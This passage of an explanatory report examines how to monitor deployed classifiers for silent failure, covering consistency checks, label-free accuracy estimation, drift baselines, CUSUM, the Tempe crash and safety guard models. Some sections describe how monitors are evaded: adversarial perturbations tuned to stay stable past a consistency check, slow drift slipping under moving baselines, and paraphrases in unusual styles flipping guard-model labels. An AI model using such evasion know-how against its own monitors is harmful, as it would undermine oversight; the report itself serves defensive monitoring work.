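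A wrong answer can also be very stable. In another test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only 2% of the usual bird and cat pictures recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test set. Yet 82% of the small changes to those test pictures did not change its label. A monitor that trusted stable answers would have accepted many of these errors.

Extra passes were more useful when the researchers averaged the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies instead of checking whether the label changed. Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 for the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks but made no difference for the thirteen varied networks.

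### Noise and deliberate attacks

Consistency did help in two situations where the original confidence was misleading, one of which was noise. On the four noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit margin's, but on blurred pictures it was about 0.04 lower. Blurring was the most useful single change on noisy pictures, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the classifier's answer then changes, the noise probably caused the original answer.

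A monitor would have trouble using this advantage in practice, because its operator would need labelled examples of similar corruption before the corruption occurred. When Kalita and Singh fitted a combination of consistency and confidence on labelled examples of the same noise, the AUROC rose by 0.13. The gain was only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean pictures, and 0.002 when they fitted it on all the other families of corruption.

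In the other situation, a deliberate attack, the researchers changed each pixel value in the pictures by up to 2/255 to cause errors by the networks. They then tested how well each score separated the altered pictures from the originals. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83 and confidence had 0.37.

An AUROC of 0.37 is worse than guessing, because a randomly chosen original picture has higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one only 37% of the time. A threshold on confidence would therefore tend to let attacked pictures through. With changes of up to 8/255, the AUROC was 0.02, and almost every attacked picture had higher confidence than a typical original.

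Distrusting high confidence instead of low confidence would catch many of these attacks, but it would also reject the classifier's best ordinary answers. It would miss unfamiliar pictures too. For example, the CIFAR-10 networks were usually less confident about photographs of house numbers than about ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, with an AUROC of 0.89.

An attacker who knows about the consistency check can also partly evade it. Kalita and Singh tried attacks designed to make the answer both wrong and stable, with changes of up to 4/255. With a moderate emphasis on stability, 70% of the attacks still changed the label, compared with 98% before, and the AUROC for detecting them fell from 0.81 to 0.67. With a strong emphasis, detection failed completely, but only 6% of the attacks changed the label.

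### What the no-flip certificate adds

A monitor can use the same study's certificate, explained earlier with the flip inequality, to identify which labels would survive the six mild changes without making those changes to each new picture. At a permitted failure rate of 5%, the certificate covered 23% of the pictures on average, and in the worst of 84 runs only 0.3% of pictures were certified and then changed label.

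Certified answers were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest, so the certificate also works as a cautious filter. But the share of certified pictures varied widely. It was 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, and 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, because the same small changes may then move the logits further. It also doesn't cover other changes, such as a rotation of 10 degrees, or ensure that the original label was right. In tests with corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the certificate happened to fail safely. It certified fewer than 1% of the pictures, and none of those changed label.

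An operator can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on pictures from the new conditions. Unlike most of the recalibration methods in the previous section, this doesn't require labels.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of a classifier's accuracy on a stream of pictures is its average confidence. This estimate is correct if the classifier is calibrated under the current conditions, but an operator can't assume that it is. For Qwen3-VL-2B at 7.8 metres of visibility, the estimate would have been 82% when the true accuracy was 38%.

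Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed Average Thresholded Confidence, or ATC. It counts how many answers pass a threshold instead of averaging their confidence. Suppose a classifier got 8 of 10 labelled pictures right, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70

1. The accuracy is 80%, so ATC needs a threshold that 80% of these answers pass. Any value between 0.80 and 0.90 will do, such as 0.85.
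2. Ten new pictures arrive without labels. Their confidences are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.82, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.68.
3. Five of the ten pass the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%.

The classifier's average confidence on the new pictures is 0.85, which would suggest an accuracy of 85%. A third method, difference of confidences, starts from the known accuracy of 80% and subtracts the fall in average confidence. That average fell from 0.91 to 0.85, so the estimate is 80 − 6 = 74%. All three estimates come from the same ten numbers, and only labels could show which is closest to the true accuracy.

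ATC assumes that wrong answers above the threshold and right answers below it are equally common, so that they cancel out. Garg and colleagues tested whether this balance holds when conditions change. The table shows each estimate's average error, in percentage points, for a DenseNet121 (a standard convolutional network) after temperature scaling on the original data.

| Test pictures | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
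|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Nonliving-26, unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

ATC was the best of the three in every row, but its estimates were still off by 14 to 20 points on unfamiliar subtypes. Su and colleagues found that classifiers make many confident errors on such pictures. Too few correct answers fall below the threshold to balance these errors, so an operator would probably get too high an accuracy estimate when new subtypes appeared.

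In most later tests, thresholding helped, and the remaining errors depended on the kind of change. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, Kalita and Singh found an average error of 4.9 points for ATC and 9.1 for average confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared average confidence with a method that uses the class frequencies in the training data as a fixed reference. Most of the second method's errors stayed below 10 points, even when the mix of the detector's answers changed a lot. But a fixed reference could mislead if the true class frequencies had changed.

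Rare classes cause another problem. If 98% of scans are healthy, a classifier that calls every scan healthy has an accuracy of 98% and finds no disease. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Using one temperature for all classes can therefore give a correct estimate of overall accuracy but wrong estimates for individual classes. Li and colleagues instead fit separate parameters for each class and average several confidence scores. In tests across six tasks and 6,572 settings, this reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification. Their method also lets a monitor estimate sensitivity, the share of diseased scans that the classifier finds, which matters more to a hospital than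 overall accuracy.

Detecting that conditions have changed is easier than estimating how accurate the classifier now is, and it may be all an operator needs. Kalita and Singh set an alarm threshold on some corruptions and tested it on others. The alarm's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to changed and unchanged conditions, was 0.94 using confidence and 0.72 using the consistency score.

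### Why no label-free estimate can work for every change

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can determine a classifier's accuracy under new conditions without assuming something about how the conditions changed. This holds even with unlimited labelled data from the old conditions and unlimited unlabelled data from the new ones, because two different changes can produce identical pictures but different accuracies.

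Take a classifier that calls a mole harmless if it looks regular and cancerous if it looks irregular. In its test data, half of the moles are cancerous. Of the harmless moles, 90% look regular, and of the cancerous ones, 60% look irregular. The classifier's accuracy is 75%, and 65% of all the moles look regular. At a new clinic, 80% of the moles look regular. There are at least two explanations:

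- The new clinic sees fewer cancers, but harmless and cancerous moles look the way they always did. For 80% of moles to look regular, 80% must be harmless. The accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%.
- The new clinic sees more regular-looking moles, but a mole with a given look is as likely to be cancerous as before. Regular-looking moles are harmless 69% of the time and irregular ones are cancerous 86% of the time. The accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.86, or about 73%.

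Accuracy has risen by 9 points in one case and fallen by about 2 in the other, but the pictures, answers and confidences are the same in both. Any method that uses only these will give the same estimate for both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to limit what prediction sets can guarantee without labels.

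Despite the theorem, an operator who knows which of these explanations is true can calculate the accuracy from the unlabelled pictures alone. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume the second explanation, in which the relationship between pictures and labels stays the same. Fog and camera faults often break this assumption, because they make different objects look alike.

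### How slow drift escapes a moving baseline

A monitor also needs a reference to compare its estimate with. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, and the monitor raises an alarm when accuracy is 3 points below the reference. For simplicity, suppose the monitor can measure accuracy exactly.

The alarm sounds on day 30 if the reference is fixed when the classifier goes into service. It never sounds if the reference is the average of the previous seven days. Those days are on average four days old and accuracy falls 0.1 points a day, so the reference is always 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points above today's accuracy.

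| Day | Accuracy lost since the start | Gap to fixed reference | Gap to previous week's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 point | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| 30 | 3 points | 3 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 10 points | 0.4 points |
| 300 | 30 points | 30 points | 0.4 points |

The weekly average would catch only a loss of at least 0.75 points a day. A monitor tracking confidence would be slower even with a fixed reference. On unfamiliar subtypes, ResNet-50's confidence fell by 0.37 points for each point of accuracy lost. At that rate, average confidence would take 81 days to fall by 3 points, by which time accuracy would have fallen by 8.

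Longer baselines catch slower drift, but they still miss drift that is slow enough. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that compares each run with the last 7 days to catch abrupt drops, and the 7-day average with a 30-day average to catch slow ones. The slow check gives a warning when the gap reaches 1 point on the system's own quality scale. If all days count equally, the two averages are centred 11.5 days apart, so a steady fall of 0.1 points a day produces a gap of 1.15 and triggers the warning, while a steady fall of 0.08 points a day produces a gap of 0.92 and never triggers it.

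A fixed reference also has a drawback, because harmless changes accumulate too. A roadside camera installed in summer will record different light in winter, even if the classifier still works well. *Q-TRACE* (2026), which monitors encrypted quantum communication for attacks, therefore uses both a fixed and a moving reference. The moving reference ignores slow, harmless drift and reacts strongly to sudden changes. An attack that builds up slowly enough can evade the moving reference, but the fixed one eventually catches it.

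Operators can also accidentally turn a fixed reference into a moving one by resetting it after every alarm or software update. *What Changed?* (2026) proposes a separate output for when the new data differ too much from the reference to compare, so that the operator knows to collect data or reset the reference. A reset is safe only if someone has checked the classifier's current accuracy with labels, because otherwise any drop in accuracy becomes part of the new reference.

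The original reference period, which is meant to define normal behaviour, can also be faulty. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the quality of language models' answers began to fall at the first turn of a conversation, so the reference period already included part of the decline.

### Tests that run every day

Measured accuracy and confidence vary from day to day, so a monitor needs a statistical test to tell a real decline from chance. *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) compares a fixed set of scores from the training data with the scores of 25 consecutive pictures in the stream. It uses the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than those in the other, and raises an alarm if a difference as large as the one observed would occur by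 chance less than 5% of the time. The scores come from the network's representation, but the same procedure would work with confidence.

Suppose a monitor runs a test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A much stricter daily threshold would prevent this, but the monitor would then miss small declines.

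Sequential tests avoid part of this trade-off by adding up evidence over time. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each day it updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (reference − x_t) − k)

Here x_t is today's accuracy and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total returns to zero on good days and grows while accuracy is more than k below the reference. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and the same loss of 0.1 points a day, the total starts growing on day 6 and passes the limit on day 15. Accuracy has then fallen by 1.5 points, half the drop that triggers the simple 3-point alarm.

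The number of false alarms depends on how much the daily measurements vary. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the days are independent, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 940 days. With the same limits and a standard deviation of 2 points, it gives one about every 27 days. An operator who set the limits during a quiet period could get far more false alarms later, even though average accuracy had not changed.

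Two recent studies ran into this problem with signals from other kinds of AI system. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested CUSUM on the prediction errors of programs that model their surroundings. CUSUM's false-positive rate was above 95%, because the ordinary variation in those errors changed over time. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* reports that rules developed on one language model did not work on two others. CUSUM caught the decline in 6 of 18 conversations with one of those two and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught it in 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations in which nothing had changed.

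The amount of data in each comparison, or window size, also matters. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), large windows can miss rapid changes, and small ones can miss gradual changes. A monitor meant to catch both a covered lens and a slowly fading one needs at least two window sizes, and each extra test adds false alarms.

### Unsteady labels before the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her. The system combined radar, laser scanning (lidar) and cameras, so it was more than an image classifier.

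| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
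| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. The changes of label also did harm, because whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one, even though she was steadily crossing the road.

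The label changes were one of several causes of the crash. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The system also wasn't designed to brake fully if that would only make a crash less severe, and it relied on the human operator, who was looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact.

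The NTSB's table records labels and predicted paths but no confidence scores. Confidence may have been low throughout, dipped each time the label changed, or stayed high through the changes, as in the example of the dog's ear that moves by one pixel. We therefore can't tell whether a confidence threshold would have given an early warning.

A monitor could have counted label changes for each tracked object without using confidence. The label had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. Whether that would have been a useful alarm depends on how often labels changed for harmless objects in ordinary traffic, since too many false alarms were the reason for the delay in braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, which reduces the harm from an unsteady label without having to detect the changes.

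### How to test a monitor

A monitor needs to be tested on gradually changing inputs whose correct answers are known before anyone relies on it. The procedure below covers both withheld answers and alarms.

1. **Prepare graded paths.** Collect or generate the same scenes at many severities of each condition the system will meet, such as fog, dusk, movement or new kinds of object. Continue until the classifier does no better than guessing. In the fog experiment, a path that stopped at 55 metres of visibility would have missed every serious failure.

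2. **Check the step size.** Follow each picture separately and record the largest change in its original-class probability over one step. Then halve the step. If the largest change also roughly halves, confidence is changing gradually at that scale. If it hardly shrinks, most of the change happens inside a single smaller step, so keep halving until the change shrinks in proportion or a step corresponds to one frame of the real camera.

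3. **Set the thresholds and count false alarms.** Choose every threshold using ordinary variation, including nights, weekends and different weather, and don't adjust it afterwards. Then run the monitor on a separate period in which accuracy has not changed. Thirty days without a false alarm are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a true rate of one every ten days.

4. **Measure the delay before an alarm.** Run the paths at several speeds, including some so slow that one day's change is smaller than the daily variation. Count the delay in errors as well as days. If a system handles 10,000 pictures a day and loses 0.1 points of accuracy a day, it makes 10 extra errors on the first day, 20 on the second and so on. An alarm on day 30 comes after 4,650 extra errors, and one on day 15 comes after 1,200.

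5. **Count the missed errors.** At each severity, record how many wrong answers pass the confidence threshold and how many right ones it withholds. Keep the severities separate, because a low average risk can hide a high risk in thick fog. Run plain confidence and the logit margin on the same paths, so that a more expensive monitor has to show that it catches more errors.

6. **Keep labelling a random sample once the system is in use.** The sample has to include high-confidence answers. If people check only the withheld pictures, they will never see a silent failure. With a true accuracy of 90%, a sample of 100 labels has a standard error of 3 points, which is too large to confirm a 3-point loss. With 900 labels the standard error is 1 point. An operator who can afford only 100 labels a week would need nine weeks to collect that many, and at 0.1 points a day accuracy would fall by another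 6 points in the meantime.

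## Do text classifiers and language-model safety classifiers have the same problem?

Text classifiers also compute logits and turn them into confidence with softmax. A website might use one to hide toxic comments, or a company to check the requests its chatbot receives. The operator sets a threshold on the confidence, so it matters whether confidence falls when accuracy does. This is harder to test with text than with images, because text has no equivalent of gradually adding fog to an image.

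### What counts as a small change to a text?

A tester can choose between four substitutes for a smooth path.

| Change | Measure of severity | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Share of letters altered | Whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy | One letter can change the meaning |
| Paraphrases | None | Whether the answer depends on wording | No natural order, and the meaning may shift |
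| Edits of meaning, such as "superb", "good", "passable", "poor" | Position in the series | Whether people and the classifier switch at the same point | The steps are unequal, and people have to judge them |
| Movement of the representation | Distance or angle | Jumps, with steps of any size | The points in between may match no real text |

In images, halving the step between inputs helps separate true jumps in confidence from coarse sampling. This soon stops working on text because the smallest step is one character. A one-character change can also justify a large change in confidence, as when replacing "now" with "not" in "I am now satisfied" reverses the meaning.

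Only a model's representation of a text can be changed in steps of any size, and Janiak and colleagues found stable regions in language models by changing representations this way. None of the studies below tracks a single text as it gradually changes. They compare groups of texts or change representations, so they are better evidence about silent failure than about jumps.

### High confidence after the embeddings have moved

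Some safety classifiers are small programs attached to a large language model. The large model turns a comment into an embedding, a list of about 1,000 numbers, and the classifier uses this list to estimate the probability that the comment is toxic. If a company updates the large model but keeps the old classifier, the embeddings change and the classifier may stop working.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They took embeddings from two Qwen language models, scaled each embedding to a length of 1, and trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers into a probability. They then added random noise to the test embeddings, rather than updating the language models, and scaled the embeddings back to a length of 1.

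Without noise, the AUROC for separating toxic comments from harmless ones was 0.85 to 0.90. At a noise level of 0.028 it was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the researchers estimate that the collapse starts at about 0.02. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of the wrong answers. The paper also reports that 38.4% of all test comments received a confident wrong answer. At that accuracy, this would be about 80% of the errors rather than 72%, so the exact share is uncertain.

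Confidence can stay high because noise may push a score well past the decision boundary. Suppose a toxic comment has a score of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. Noise of +4 raises the score to 6 and the confidence to 0.998. Noise of −4 lowers the score to −2, so the classifier labels the comment harmless, again with a confidence of 0.88.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that monitoring average confidence would not reliably reveal the failure. This is true if the monitor uses average confidence to estimate accuracy, since the estimate would be 73% when the actual accuracy is 52%. But a monitor that compares average confidence with a fixed reference should detect the fall of 0.12, because the standard error with 2,000 test comments is at most 0.006. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes a drift test of this general kind, based on the distribution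 of recent scores.

### How large is a shift of 0.02?

Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as a shift of about 1 degree, or 2% of the embedding's length. Their formula describes a much larger one, because it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every number in the embedding. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of the noise for 1,000 numbers is about

0.02 × √1,000 = 0.63

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the embedding, whose length is 1. The angle between the old and new embeddings therefore has a tangent of 0.63, which makes it about 32 degrees. Noise of only 0.0006 per number would produce a shift of 1 degree. A typical number in an embedding of length 1 is about 0.03, so noise of 0.02 is nearly two-thirds of that.

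In the same study, noise below 0.01 lowered AUROC by less than 5%. A noise level of 0.01 corresponds to about 17 degrees, so the classifiers tolerated a sizeable shift before they failed.

The researchers tried two other kinds of shift, and the same nominal level means something different for each. The angles below follow from their formulas.

| Kind of shift | Angle at 0.02 | Angle at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
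| Separate random noise for each comment | 31–33° | 77–78° |
| One fixed shift for all comments | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| One rotation for all comments | 1.8° | 13.5° |

They report that all three reduced AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the highest level. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas. A fixed shift adds the same amount to every comment's score, apart from a slight effect from rescaling, so it should hardly change the ranking of the comments or the AUROC. The rotation moves embeddings by less than 17 degrees, and noise that moved them that far did little harm.

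The paper's explanation doesn't fit the collapse well either. It calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at a noise level of 0.02, which puts a typical score 1.67 standard deviations from the decision boundary. At that distance, noise would change only about 5% of labels. The classifier may have amplified the noise, since it divides each input number by its usual spread before applying the weights, but the paper doesn't test this. Its figures show that a classifier can be confident and useless at the same time, but not that a 1-degree shift is enough to cause this.

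### Does random noise resemble a model update?

The noise was drawn separately for each comment, so two nearly identical comments could move in unrelated directions. A real update changes the language model once for all comments, so similar comments should move in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may cause different kinds of drift.

Tests on real successors of a model give more favourable results. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers of a model's internal activations, to detect harmful requests. He trained one on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors: a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the developer's own chat version. He concludes that the probes could be reused in these model families. However, on one test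 set they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful.

*Represented but misread* (2026) found similar results for probes that detect who wrote a text. It measured separation by d′, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. Moving a probe between a base model and its final version lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average when the probe used activations from the text itself. For example, if d′ fell from 1.5 to 1.35, AUROC would fall from about 0.86 to 0.83. Probes transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

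The type of probe also affects how well it keeps working as the model changes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a language model would do on tests as its training continued. One type, trained on an early version of the model, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the last version, while another type's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

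A probe can become badly calibrated after an update even if it still separates cases. Sahoo and colleagues therefore sensibly advise checking safety classifiers on labelled examples after every update, although random noise probably exaggerates the danger. Their claim that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate has weaker support, because they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned one with 4 billion, and the difference in size could explain the result.

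### Confidence in words and confidence in probabilities

A language model can also generate a confidence score, such as "Confidence: 85". Because this score is generated text, it need not match the probabilities the model used to produce its answer.

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared the two on gradually degraded images. He showed 100 photographs of food to two models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, and asked them to choose the dish from four options. He tested the photographs unaltered and with three grades each of compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution, which gave 3,800 answers in all. He measured internal confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

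Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Condition | Wrong answers, of about 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur, grade 3 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Reduced resolution, grade 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
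| Low light, grade 2 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Glare, grade 3 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, grade 3 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The result for unaltered photographs is weak evidence because it depends on a single error. The four middle rows are better evidence, and in three of them the 95% intervals for the two scores don't overlap. SmolVLM gave a usable confidence number in only one of 15 attempts. Its internal confidence separated right from wrong answers less well, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96.

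Stated and internal confidence both fell much less than accuracy in the darkest photographs, which had 15% of their original brightness and added noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence fell by 0.03 and its internal confidence by 0.06. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence from 0.94 to 0.84. Fauzan and Surya found the same pattern in thick fog.

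Averaging probabilities over tokens may contribute to the problem. Suppose the name of a dish takes four tokens and only the first, which determines the dish, is uncertain. If the first token has a probability of 0.4 and the other three have 0.99 each, the average is 0.84. Using the probability of each whole option, as in the fog experiment, would avoid this effect, although confidence stayed too high there as well.

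Temperature scaling made Qwen2-VL's calibration worse on the darkest photographs, where it mattered most, increasing the expected calibration error (ECE) from 65% to 76%. On clean photographs, the model was right 99% of the time but its stated confidence was about 0.90, so the fitted temperature of 0.5 raised its confidence.

### Safety classifiers and changes of wording

A guard model is a language model trained to label a request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Its confidence usually comes from applying softmax to the logits of the two label words.

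*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether six guard models gave a reply the same label after it was reworded. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" had a safety score of 0.98, but the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, and the guard model labelled it unsafe.

A language model paraphrased each reply several times, and a reply counted as changed if at least one paraphrase changed its label. Among replies with an original safety score of at least 0.75, fewer than 1% changed. The rate was 24% to 83% for scores in the middle and 36% to 75% for scores of 0.25 or less. The last group was probably very small, since one of its reported rates, 35.71%, matches 5 replies out of 14.

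Replies with high safety scores changed label much more often when the paraphrases imitated unusual styles, such as legal language or pirate talk. The table shows the share of high-scoring replies that changed label.

| Guard model | Ordinary paraphrases | Unusual styles |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.1% | 18.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.8% | 49.4% |
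| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.5% | 11.5% |

Some of these changes may be justified, because not every paraphrase kept the meaning. The researchers used a language model to remove bad paraphrases, but on a standard test only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted at its basic setting were equivalent. Counting any change within a set also overstates the risk for a single rewording, just as counting the worst of 20 video frames overstates the risk for a single frame.

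Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give similar scores to all paraphrases of a reply. This reduced label changes on ordinary paraphrases, but for three of the six models it increased label changes among high-scoring replies in unusual styles. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 25.6% to 18.3% for LLaMA Guard 8B but rose from 8.7% to 12.7% for Granite Guardian 8B.

They also report that temperature scaling cut label changes among ShieldGemma's middle scores from 50% to 3%. Temperature scaling never changes a label, so it can't have prevented any of these changes. It must have moved other replies into the middle group, which lowered the group's rate of label changes.

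### Changes of source model and language

A guard model may also have to judge replies from a chatbot that was not represented in its training data. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models and found that several gave most of their answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. On replies to deliberately difficult requests, Llama-Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% depending on which of ten chatbots had written the replies. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%, although it was trained on replies from a wider range of models. The requests were unusual and the guard models are now old, so these figures show that the source of a reply can affect calibration, but not how much it does today.

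The evidence on changes of language is more recent and much broader. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability to each option in a list. The tasks, which included detecting harmful text, used the same questions in English and 13 other languages, so the content stayed the same, as it does in clean and corrupted versions of a photograph.

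For each model, they also found the confidence threshold above which 95% of its English answers were right, and applied that threshold to the other languages. The table shows the changes from English in percentage points, averaged over the 25 models.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
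| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

Across all 13 languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8, about half as much as it should have. In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%.

The mismatch was wider on safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. It was widest in Swahili, where the two changes differed by 11.6 points. People had translated the Swahili toxicity examples and a language model had translated the Tamil ones, which explains part of the difference between languages. Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same questions from two other tests, and the models did better on the machine version in all 23 comparisons. A company that tests its safety classifier only on machine translations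 could therefore underestimate the problem.

The base model made a large difference to accuracy in Tamil. The eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 percentage points, and the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Qwen3.8 already had this weakness before it was trained to make decisions.

Recalibrating for each language helped. With 500 labelled examples per language, a new threshold brought accuracy among accepted answers back to 94.9%, but the models then accepted only 60% of Tamil answers, compared with 80% at the English threshold. A separate temperature for each language lowered the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, also attributes the classifier's difficulty with unfamiliar data to calibration and finds that temperature scaling carries over.

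### Which explanations carry over from images?

Silent failure clearly occurs in text classifiers, where researchers have measured it directly. The evidence on the other mechanisms is indirect, so what follows is partly inference.

Text classifiers should have steep margins too, since they use the same softmax. In the example of the two refusals, the safety score fell from 0.98 to 0.41, which means the logit for "safe" fell by 4.3 relative to the logit for "unsafe". Softmax alone can't explain that drop, because a harmless change of wording moved the logits themselves a long way.

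Logits growing without limit far from the training data are probably less of a problem for classifiers like those of Sahoo and colleagues, because every embedding has a length of 1, which limits any weighted sum of its numbers. Overlap between representations seems more likely to cause trouble. When probes flag harmless requests that sound harmful, it may be because the language model represents them similarly to harmful requests.

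Aliasing should not carry over to ordinary language models, because they keep a representation for every token instead of discarding positions between layers. But a typing error that a reader barely notices might still make their confidence jump, because it can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens and so change the model's input a lot. A tester could check this by comparing errors that split a word into more tokens with errors that leave the number of tokens the same.
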